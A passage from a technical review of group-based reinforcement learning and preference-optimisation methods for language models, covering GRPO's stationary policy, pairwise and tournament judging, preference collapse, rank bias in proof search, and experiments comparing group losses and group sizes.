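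This may be because a pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong, which leaves only presentation to decide between them. A judge that sees one solution at a time can give both the same verdict, and the pair then adds nothing to the update. For images, presentation is part of the quality that training is meant to improve, so rewarding it does less harm.

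Kenton and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it had no separate validation problems. But it gave both setups the same judge and the same total number of judgements, whereas Pref-GRPO's main comparison changed the judge as well. Their finding also fits the pattern in GOPO, where relative rewards move the policy towards the judge's preferences more quickly and the result depends on how good those preferences are.

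### Fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for sixteen. The extra time can be modest if the judge runs in parallel. With groups of eight, Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds of judging per training step for pairwise comparisons and 3 seconds for single scores. With groups of sixteen, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. A model that ranks several responses in one pass can use less compute than one that scores them separately. For 100 training steps, Niu and colleagues estimate 79.1 GPU-hours with their ranking model, 85.5 with a scoring model and 72.8 with an automatic check alone.

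Long research reports take longer to judge, and several methods for such tasks use tournaments. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares five tournament formats and treats the full round robin, in which every response is compared with every other, as the standard for the rest. A knockout among eight responses needs only seven judgements, but its result depends on the draw. Even with a perfect judge, a random draw pairs the two best responses in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best is then eliminated without a win.

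*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the knockout with new draws. A response earns one point for each round it wins, and its reward is its total rescaled to between 0 and 1. Repetition removes the luck of the draw but doesn't reproduce win rates. In the running example, A always earns two points, B earns one in two draws out of three, C earns one in the remaining draw, and D earns none. B averages 0.67 points and the group averages 0.75, so B is below average, as in GRPO. A knockout rewards the winner more than a round robin does, because a response that loses a round can't earn any more points.

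The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with eight reports per question, and scored it on Deep Research Bench:

| Comparisons | Judge calls per question | Score after one epoch | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
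| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

GRPO with one overall score per report reached 38.6 after one epoch and fell to 32.1 after two, so comparisons of any kind did much better. The differences between tournaments are harder to trust, because chance differences between runs seem to be as large as the effects of the design. More repeats should only make the rewards less noisy, yet three knockouts gave the best result after one epoch and the worst after two. The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the reports in both training and the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned its quirks would score well.

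*Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses comparisons for groups in which the automatic check doesn't distinguish between the responses. As each new response arrives, the judge compares it with the current best, median and worst. The number of judgements grows in proportion to the group size, so sixteen responses need about 42 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Raw win rates would be misleading because they depend on which opponents each response faced, so the method fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which account for the strength of the opponents. Unlike ranks, these scores also measure how far apart the responses are.

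### Preferences that go in a circle

Win rates exist even when the verdicts don't fit any order. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Response A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No single score per response can reproduce these results, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. In a group of only these three responses, each has a win rate of one half and an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't change.

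Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent such cycles. It places each response at a point in each of k planes. In a plane where all the points are at the same distance from the centre, the score of response i against response j is proportional to

sin(angle of i − angle of j)

Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. The model sums the scores from the k planes, using weights that depend on the prompt, and applies a logistic function to turn the total into a probability.

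The training method, GPRL, averages each response's scores against the rest of its group, separately in each plane. It standardises these averages within each plane, then adds them up using the model's weights to get one advantage per response. GPRL also tracks how the variation among responses is divided between the planes. If one plane's share grows too far beyond its initial level, GPRL lowers that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This is meant to stop the policy from improving one quality, such as length, at the expense of all the others.

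Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with eight responses per prompt, GPRL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. GPRL's lead was smaller without the length adjustment, at 48.3% to 40.5%, though its answers were also shorter on average. Umer and colleagues compared the two methods at the third epoch, when GRPO had already passed its peak.

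Cycles probably contributed little to this result. One plane can represent a cycle, but the method scored only 44.2% with one. The averaging step also removes cycles before they reach the policy. If three responses beat one another in a perfect circle, each averages zero against the others, just as their win rates are equal. The gain came with three planes, and part of it is due to the monitoring, which has no effect with one plane and added 3.7 points with three. Standardising all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made the answers longer.

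Standardising each plane separately stops a plane with large scores from dominating the others. It also enlarges trivial differences, as it does for single scores, because a plane in which the eight responses barely differ gets the same spread as one in which they differ greatly. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that it will amplify any bias already in the preference model.

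## Which policy each scheme favours in the long run

The coefficients describe a single training step. Each step changes the policy, which changes the responses it samples and their advantages. If training converges, it reaches a stationary policy, which the training rule leaves unchanged when applied to the policy's own samples.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Its stationary policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the exact solution from which DPO is derived. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO has a different stationary policy.

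### Solving for GRPO's stationary policy

Vojnovic and Yun drop clipping, treat each response as a whole instead of token by token, and let the policy assign any probabilities to a prompt's responses. They then analyse the reward and the penalty separately.

Let a(y) be the average advantage of response y when the other G − 1 responses in its group come from the current policy. Vojnovic and Yun call this the group-relative preference for y. In groups of two, a(y) is the chance that y scores higher than another response sampled from the policy, minus the chance that it scores lower. In very large groups, a(y) is y's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards.

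For the penalty, GRPO charges each sampled response β times

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

Over samples from π, the average of π₀/π is 1, so the average of the whole expression is KL(π, π₀), as intended. But training uses the gradient of the expression, computed with the samples held fixed, which leaves out the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. The resulting derivative with respect to π(y) is 1 − π₀/π, whereas the derivative of the true KL divergence is 1 + log(π/π₀).

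The expression 1 − π₀/π is, apart from the constant 1, the derivative of KL(π₀, π), the usual divergence with its two policies swapped. The constant has no effect because the probabilities must sum to one. Vojnovic and Yun call the swapped version the reverse KL divergence, though some papers use that name for the usual one. The swapped version averages log(π₀/π) over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference policy can produce.

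At a stationary policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so a(y) − β(1 − π₀/π) must be the same for every response the policy uses. Its average over the policy is zero, because advantages sum to zero in every group and π₀/π averages 1. The common value is therefore zero, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

This equation must still be solved for π, because a(y) depends on π. It also implies that every response with nonzero probability has an expected advantage below β.

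Replacing exp(a/β) with 1/(1 − a/β) makes little difference when the expected advantage a is small compared with β, but a large difference otherwise. A response with an expected advantage of 0.9β becomes ten times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the exponential would make it about 2.5 times as likely. A response at −9β keeps a tenth of its reference probability, whereas the exponential would reduce it to about 0.0001 of that probability.

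### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy gives the better one 10% of the time, and β is 0.5. Write p for the policy's chance of giving the better answer and p₀ for the reference policy's chance. The stationary equation then reduces to

p − p₀ = s/β

where s is the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group. A group of two has a standard deviation of 1/2 if its answers differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so s = p(1 − p). In very large groups, s = √(p(1 − p)). Solving for p gives:

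| Policy | Chance of the better answer |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.45 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.59 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.79 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.84 |

Group size affects both how noisy GRPO's updates are and which policy it favours in the long run. With larger groups, GRPO favours the better answer more strongly, because the standardised advantage of a rare success can grow with group size.

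The reward gap, by contrast, has no effect on the GRPO rows. If the rewards were 0.1 and 0, standard RLHF would give the better answer only 12% of the time, but GRPO's result would not change. In groups of two, the result depends on how reliably one answer beats the other. If a noisy judge prefers the better answer 75% of the time, the margin between its wins and losses is 0.5, and the stationary probability falls from 0.59 to 0.32.

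GRPO sometimes suppresses the worse answer less than standard RLHF does. With β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, standard RLHF would give the worse answer about once in eight billion tries. GRPO would still give it 3.6% of the time with groups of two and 0.13% with very large groups, because the reverse KL divergence heavily penalises dropping an answer that the reference policy often gives.

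The two methods differ most on answers that the reference policy almost never gives. If the better answer starts with a probability of one in a million and β is 0.5, standard RLHF raises that probability to about seven in a million. GRPO's stationary policy gives the answer half the time with groups of two and 80% of the time with very large groups. Vojnovic and Yun prove lower bounds of 1 − β and 1/(1 + β²) for these two cases, for any nonzero starting probability. A real training run would first have to sample the answer, which would happen about once in 125,000 groups of eight.

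### Getting back to standard RLHF

Two changes to GRPO lead back to standard RLHF: using the gradient of the true KL divergence, and not dividing by the standard deviation. For the same question and very large groups, the four combinations give these chances of the better answer:

| Penalty | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO's | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| True KL | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Correcting only the penalty makes the policy more extreme. As the policy approaches certainty, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it magnifies the reward faster than the logarithm in the true KL penalty grows. A larger β can prevent this, but the outcome may depend on the starting point. At β = 5, there are stationary policies at 16% and 99.96%. A policy that starts at the reference settles at 16%, while one that starts above 99.96% continues towards 100%.

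Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies this combination of standardised advantages and true KL penalty for right-or-wrong rewards. He adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, and assumes that each round solves its objective exactly. He proves that the chance of success at the fixed point is always higher than under the reference policy. In the example with β = 0.5, a single exact round would raise the probability of the better answer from 10% to almost 99%.

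With both changes, the match with RLHF is exact except for a factor of (G − 1)/G, which comes from using the group mean. The better answer therefore reaches 0.23 with groups of two and 0.39 with groups of eight, and it approaches 0.45 as the groups grow.

Multiplying GRPO's expression by π/π_old, the ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples, easily corrects the penalty by restoring the missing effect. The π₀/π terms in the gradient then cancel, leaving log(π/π₀) ∇log π, which averages to the true KL gradient. Half the square of log(π/π₀) has the same gradient when the samples come from the current policy, although *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that its average value is not the KL divergence. GRPO's original expression does average to the KL divergence, but its gradient is wrong.

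*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later model from the company that introduced GRPO, describes both changes. It subtracts the group mean without dividing, and multiplies the penalty by the ratio. The report gives stability as the reason for the second change. When a sampled token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, π₀/π is huge and the penalty's gradient becomes very noisy. For a token a thousand times less likely, the old weight is about 1,000, while the logarithm is about 7. The report also finds that a weak penalty, or none at all, can work better for mathematics.

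Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the choice of penalty by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with RLOO advantages, which involve no division by the standard deviation. They used two formulas for the penalty, the plain log-ratio and GRPO's expression, and either subtracted each from the reward or differentiated it as a separate term:

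| Formula | Subtracted from the reward | Separate term |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | correct gradient, stable | wrong gradient, unstable |
| GRPO's expression | wrong gradient, collapsed | wrong gradient, stable |

As a separate term, the log-ratio has an average gradient of zero, because ∇log π averages to zero, so it adds only noise. Training was stable with GRPO's own arrangement, but Shah and colleagues found that the arrangement with the correct gradient produced better models on maths and on university-level science questions outside the training data.

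### A higher average or more wins

When each response has a fixed reward, the response with the highest reward also wins the most comparisons. When rewards vary, the kind of response with the highest average reward may not win the most comparisons. Suppose a policy can write two kinds of response to a prompt. The first always scores 5. The second scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 3.6 but wins 60% of its comparisons against the first.

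If the reference policy writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.5, the stationary policies are:

| Training | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 94% | 6% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 81% | 19% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 40% | 60% |

Starting from an even mix, GRPO thus pushes towards the erratic kind in groups of two, three or four and towards the steady kind in groups of five. In a pair, only the sign of the difference between rewards matters, so a five-point loss counts only as much as a one-point win. In larger groups, the sizes of the differences also have some effect.

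Whether to favour the policy with the higher average score or the one that wins more often depends on what the scores represent. If a score of 0 stands for a dangerous mistake, counting wins hides how bad the losses are. If the scores come from a reward model that ranks responses more reliably than it measures the gaps between them, the average of 3.6 may mean very little. Methods that replace rewards with ranks or win rates favour the policy that wins more often, whatever the group size.

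The two goals can also disagree when the policy's choice of probabilities is constrained. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must write the first exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from mixing the first two responses. Always writing the third averages 0.69 but beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can impose a similar constraint. Sharing parameters between responses could too.

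### The win-rate case as a game

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people would choose one response over another. The goal of training is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game between two policies, where each one's payoff is its chance of winning.

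If one response beats every other, the equilibrium without a penalty is to write that response every time. In the example above, the policy would always write the erratic kind. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this result barely depends on how the payoff is scaled. It holds as long as every chance of winning below one half gets a lower payoff than a tie, and no chance above one half does. Small errors in the preference model therefore don't affect the result unless they change which of two responses the model predicts most people prefer.

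A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. It then satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β)

where P(y beats π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard idea in economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

GRPO with groups of two comes close to this. Its expected advantage is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 2P(y beats π) − 1. With the true KL penalty, its stationary policy is therefore exactly the Nash equilibrium for a penalty half as strong. With GRPO's own penalty, the expected advantage is the same, but 1/(1 − a/β) replaces the exponential.

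This connection doesn't hold for larger groups, because standardised rewards then depend on the distances between rewards. It does hold for win rates at any group size, because a response's average win rate against samples from the policy is always P(y beats π). GOPO's advantage, 4w − 2, would therefore lead to the Nash equilibrium for a penalty of β/4 if it were combined with a true KL penalty.

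### Preference collapse and preference matching

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, then without a penalty, both maximising the average reward and the Nash equilibrium produce the majority's answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for a model virtually ignoring a minority's preference, and proposes preference matching as the alternative. A policy matches preferences if π(y) is proportional to exp r(y), so that it writes two answers in the same ratio as people choose between them.

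The usual KL penalty prevents the policy from always giving the majority answer, but it doesn't make the policy's answer frequencies match people's preferences. At β = 1, standard RLHF multiplies people's odds by those of the reference policy. If 70% of people prefer an answer that the reference policy gives only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues found that for many pairs of sampled responses, the reference policy's relative probability of one response over the other was close to 0% or 100%, perhaps because a response's probability shrinks with every extra token. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even.

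Their remedy follows from the objective. Getting a policy proportional to exp r requires maximising the average of r − log π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are, and the reference policy no longer appears. The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1, because any other value would flatten or sharpen the preferences.

Rewarding entropy is a serious problem for language because it gives some probability to nonsense, which makes up nearly all possible strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which rises as a model's text becomes less predictable, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

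The restricted method reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of sampled responses, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long, and its measured entropy, an indicator of how varied its responses are, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

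Matching the split in people's preferences also makes sense only for questions of taste or opinion, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If 70% of people chose the right answer to a sum, a model that matched them would get it wrong 30% of the time.

Game-based training can preserve some variety only when no response beats all the others, as with cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three nearly equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher than the others, so maximising the reward produces only that answer. The Nash equilibrium gives all three answers almost equal probability, and small changes in group sizes shift these probabilities only slightly. However, Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches preferences exactly, even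 when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### What training reaches in practice

Clipping doesn't change the stationary equation. At a stationary policy, the current and sampling policies agree, so every probability ratio is 1 and lies inside the clipping range. But clipping does change the path the policy takes during training, and therefore the result of a run that stops early or could end at more than one policy.

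Most runs stop before reaching the stationary policy. For right-or-wrong rewards, β = 0.04 and groups of 64, the stationary equation predicts a success rate above 99% on any problem that the reference policy can solve at all. The main *DeepSeekMath* run used those settings and ended at about 52% on MATH test problems. The prediction applies to training problems, but the gap is still far too large to treat the stationary probabilities as forecasts. Mroueh proves that approximate training stays near his fixed point, but only if the errors in each round remain small.

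The equations also treat every prompt separately, so they leave out the conflicts between prompts that make the arcsine objective's weights matter. Responses to the same prompt share parameters too, and the policy generates them token by token. Zhou and colleagues show that GRPO's separate ratio for each token reduces noise but adds a bias that analysing whole responses does not capture.

These gaps especially matter for variety among correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct responses have the same expected advantage, so the stationary equation multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. If one correct proof was three times as likely as another before training, it should still be three times as likely afterwards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that this does not hold in actual training.

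He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes formal proofs, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. A proof checker supplied the rewards. GRPO clearly raised the chance of finding a proof within 1 to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the original for large numbers of attempts, up to 512. They then ranked the correct proofs in each group by their original probability. GRPO had usually made the likeliest proofs more likely but had almost never done so for the least likely ones, a pattern they call rank bias.

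Proofs that a model rarely produces matter when a user can make many attempts. If the chance of a correct proof is 1 in 512, raising it by a fifth adds only 0.04 percentage points to the success rate for one attempt, but increases the rate for 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. If the chance is already one half, the same relative increase adds ten percentage points for one attempt and almost nothing for 512.

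He et al. attribute the bias towards correct responses that are already likely to the optimiser, not to GRPO's objective. A simple policy with one adjustable logit per response shows how this could happen. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong one has 60%. The policy samples the likelier correct response three times as often, so gradient ascent raises its logit three times as fast. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the likelier correct response has a probability of 95% and the other has fallen to 4%. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 24, even though they always received the same reward. A KL penalty would restore the original ratio, but only if training continued long enough.

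The proposed remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to about a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs that are more likely than others in their group. Wrong proofs still get zero. In a group of four whose three most likely responses are correct, each correct response would have an advantage of 0.58 without the unlikeliness reward. With it, the advantages are 0.41 for the most likely, 0.57 for the next and 0.74 for the least likely of the three.

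When most attempts succeed, correctness doesn't determine the direction of each update. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely, the twelve likeliest correct proofs receive less than the group's average reward, so training makes them less likely. He et al. say that correctness still determines the direction, because they skip groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, but that rule wouldn't exclude this group.

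A second remedy is to take more gradient steps on each batch. Once the more likely proofs reach the clipping limit, later steps act mainly on the less likely ones. This effect depends entirely on clipping, which the stationary analysis leaves out. Each extra pass over the batch adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved during a single pass through them, when each theorem was still new to the model:

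| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes per batch | 8,065 |

The four modified versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's. In a separate control, the stronger penalty alone prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the untrained model. The remedies therefore seem to account for most of the gain at large numbers of attempts, while slightly lowering success with one or two.

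In a larger run, He and colleagues compared the best version with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which its developers had trained from the same starting point with GRPO. On 200 held-out theorems, the new model solved 84.3% within 32 attempts and 88.8% within 128, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 84.8% and 87.5%. On the public miniF2F benchmark, the new model solved slightly fewer theorems at both limits. These differences are about as large as the reported variation between trials, and the two models trained on different theorems, so the comparison is weak evidence of the remedy's effect.

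## Experiments on the choice of scheme and the size of the group

Stationary policies are of little use for predicting the result of a run that stops after a thousand updates, so choosing a scheme also requires experiments. Many published comparisons test one new method against a few older ones, but Leng and colleagues trained the same models on the same groups with all four losses that compare winners with losers: all-pairs, mean-versus-mean, MPO and softmax.

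### Four group losses against single pairs

The offline experiments used prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public preference dataset, and three instruction-tuned models with 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on groups of eight winners and eight losers, and the largest on groups of eight responses in total. Each run lasted up to 1,139 updates, with 128 prompts per update. For comparison, Leng and colleagues ran DPO on one random pair from each group, DPO on the best and worst responses, and ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. All the DPO and group runs in the table also included a fine-tuning term on the winners. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks (13 for the smallest model) in maths, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

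| Training | 4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that group losses consistently beat single-pair training. All four group losses beat DPO with random pairs on the 7B and 32B models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, but on the 4B model softmax ties with DPO and the other three score lower.

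Most of the improvement is in maths:

| Model and tasks | DPO, random pair | Group losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths | 21.4 | 21.6 to 22.3 |
| 4B, other | 37.8 | 36.0 to 37.8 |
| 7B, maths | 46.5 | 51.1 to 52.6 |
| 7B, other | 49.8 | 49.7 to 51.8 |
| 32B, maths | 52.8 | 57.7 to 59.8 |
| 32B, other | 59.0 | 57.3 to 59.5 |

Outside maths, all-pairs is the only group loss with a higher average than DPO on the 32B model, by half a point. The averages don't show that the 32B model got worse at ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. It scored 30.0 before training, 19.1 after random-pair DPO and between 12.1 and 21.5 after the group losses.

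On the two larger models, the best-against-worst pair gains about two points over a random pair, roughly three-fifths of what all-pairs gains, though it also uses only two responses per prompt. On the 32B model, it ties with softmax and beats mean-versus-mean. All-pairs stays ahead of it by 1.5 points on the 7B model and 1.2 on the 32B. The comparison slightly favours the best-against-worst pair, because choosing it requires the reward order within each set, which the group losses ignore.

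### How far to trust the differences

Leng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of chance differences is unknown. They tested the model on maths tasks every 100 updates and reported either the checkpoint with the highest maths score or the last one, whichever did better. For the two smaller models, they also tried four values of β with most of the losses and reported the best, so a score in the first table can be the best of eight. This selection raises every score and makes a lead of a point or less hard to interpret. On the 32B model, the two checkpoints from a single run differ by up to 0.7 points.

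On the 7B model, β made more difference than the choice of group loss:

| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| All-pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

With each loss at its best β, the four group losses score within 1.1 points of one another. A poor β lowers the all-pairs score by more than six points. Unlike the others, mean-versus-mean changes little with β and does best at the highest value. The 32B runs all used β = 2, which was the worst setting for mean-versus-mean on the 7B model and may be why it came last on the 32B model. At β = 2, all-pairs comes first on both the 7B and 32B models, followed by MPO, softmax and mean-versus-mean, but on the 4B model mean-versus-mean comes first and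 softmax last.

The group runs also trained on up to eight times as many responses per update as the single-pair runs. A fairer test of efficiency would train DPO on more prompts or for several passes over the data.

The learning rate was also the same throughout. AdamW takes larger steps on average when the gradient is less noisy, so some of all-pairs' lead over random pairs could come from moving the model further in the same number of updates. Similarly, some of GOPO's lead over GRPO could come from its larger advantages.

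### The likelihood term on winners

The fine-tuning term that accompanies these losses is

−α × average log-probability per token of the winner

with α = 1. Researchers call it a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, and its purpose is to stop the winners from losing probability.

That drop in probability can be very large even when the preference loss is small. When log-probabilities are divided by length, a response's implicit score is β times its average log-ratio per token. With β = 2, a winner with a score of −2 and a loser with a score of −5 have a gap of 3, and the DPO loss is only 0.05. But each token of the winner is on average 2.7 times less likely than under the reference policy, so a 200-token winner is less likely by a factor of about 10⁸⁷.

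For a single pair with β = 2, and without the division by length, the preference loss initially pushes the winner up and the loser down, each with weight 1. The likelihood term adds another 1 to the winner. Once the gap reaches 3, the preference weights have shrunk to 0.09, but the likelihood term still contributes 1, so training on a well-separated pair is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the winner.

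Removing the term had drastic effects on the 7B model. All the runs in this table used β = 2:

| Loss | With the term | Without it, better checkpoint | Without it, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 48.5 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 49.8 | 42.2 | 2.1 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| All-pairs | 52.0 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 46.1 | 8.8 |

Without the term, the group losses reached their best maths scores after 200 or 300 updates and then collapsed, ending far below the untrained model's 39.0. Random-pair DPO lost about three points but did not collapse. Without the term, every loss on the 4B model ended below the untrained model's 27.9, with DPO at 24.1 and the group losses between 8.6 and 17.5.

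The advantage of groups on the 7B model therefore depends on the likelihood term. Without it, no group loss beats DPO by more than 0.3 points, even at its better checkpoint, and two trail DPO by more than three points. The collapse of all-pairs also fits the idea that less noisy gradients move the policy further. All-pairs and random-pair DPO minimize the same average loss, so if that loss leads the policy to a bad region, all-pairs would reach it sooner because its gradients are less noisy.

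Leng and colleagues ran the offline experiments without the term only at β = 2. A larger β might have prevented some of the collapses, because it reaches the same gap in implicit scores with a smaller change in probabilities. The results show that the term works at this setting, but other safeguards may work too.

### Fresh samples with an automatic check

For the online experiments, Leng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on maths problems for 100 steps, with eight new responses per problem and β = 5. Here the group losses have a practical advantage. The policy has to generate several responses anyway to find a right and a wrong one, and DPO then trains on only two of them. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

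| Loss | Without the likelihood term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

Fine-tuning on the correct responses alone scored 43.1. With the likelihood term, the group losses scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than DPO. Adding the term to DPO raised its score by 2.2 points, so the term matters about as much as using the whole group. All-pairs was the best loss offline on the larger models but the weakest group loss here, which is another reason to doubt that the four have a fixed order.

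Each score is the best of up to twenty tests in a run, made every five steps. This favours runs with large fluctuations and hides any later collapse. The experiment didn't include GRPO, so it doesn't show whether these losses are better than mean-centred rewards for online training. In the GraphDPO experiments, GRPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO.

### More stored responses per prompt

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size on the 7B model. With one winner and one loser, all four losses reduce to DPO, so the first row of the table gives DPO's score at the β used in each column:

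| Responses per prompt | Mean-versus-mean, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

For the last three losses, groups of eight responses give most of the gain. Going from eight to sixteen adds 0.8 points for MPO and 0.3 for all-pairs, and lowers softmax by 0.9. Mean-versus-mean seems to benefit most from larger groups, partly because its column uses a β that suits groups of sixteen and is very poor for pairs. With sixteen responses, it gains 7.9 points over pairs at that β, but 2.7 over DPO at DPO's own best β.

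Leng and colleagues attribute the levelling off to diminishing returns and added noise. The way groups are formed could contribute to both. If a group of eight consists of the top four and bottom four candidates, enlarging it to sixteen adds responses nearer the middle of the ranking. These responses have rewards that are closer together, so their labels are less reliable and their comparisons matter less.

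### Two responses instead of sixteen

The choice of group size is different in reinforcement learning, because every extra response must be generated during training. Wu and colleagues, who argue that GRPO is a form of DPO, tested whether two responses per problem are enough. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small DeepSeek reasoning model for ten passes over about 7,500 problems from either MATH or the DAPO collection. Each update used 512 responses, either sixteen for each of 32 problems or two for each of 256.

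The table shows accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model and training problems | Untrained | Two responses | Sixteen responses | Training hours, two and sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
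| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

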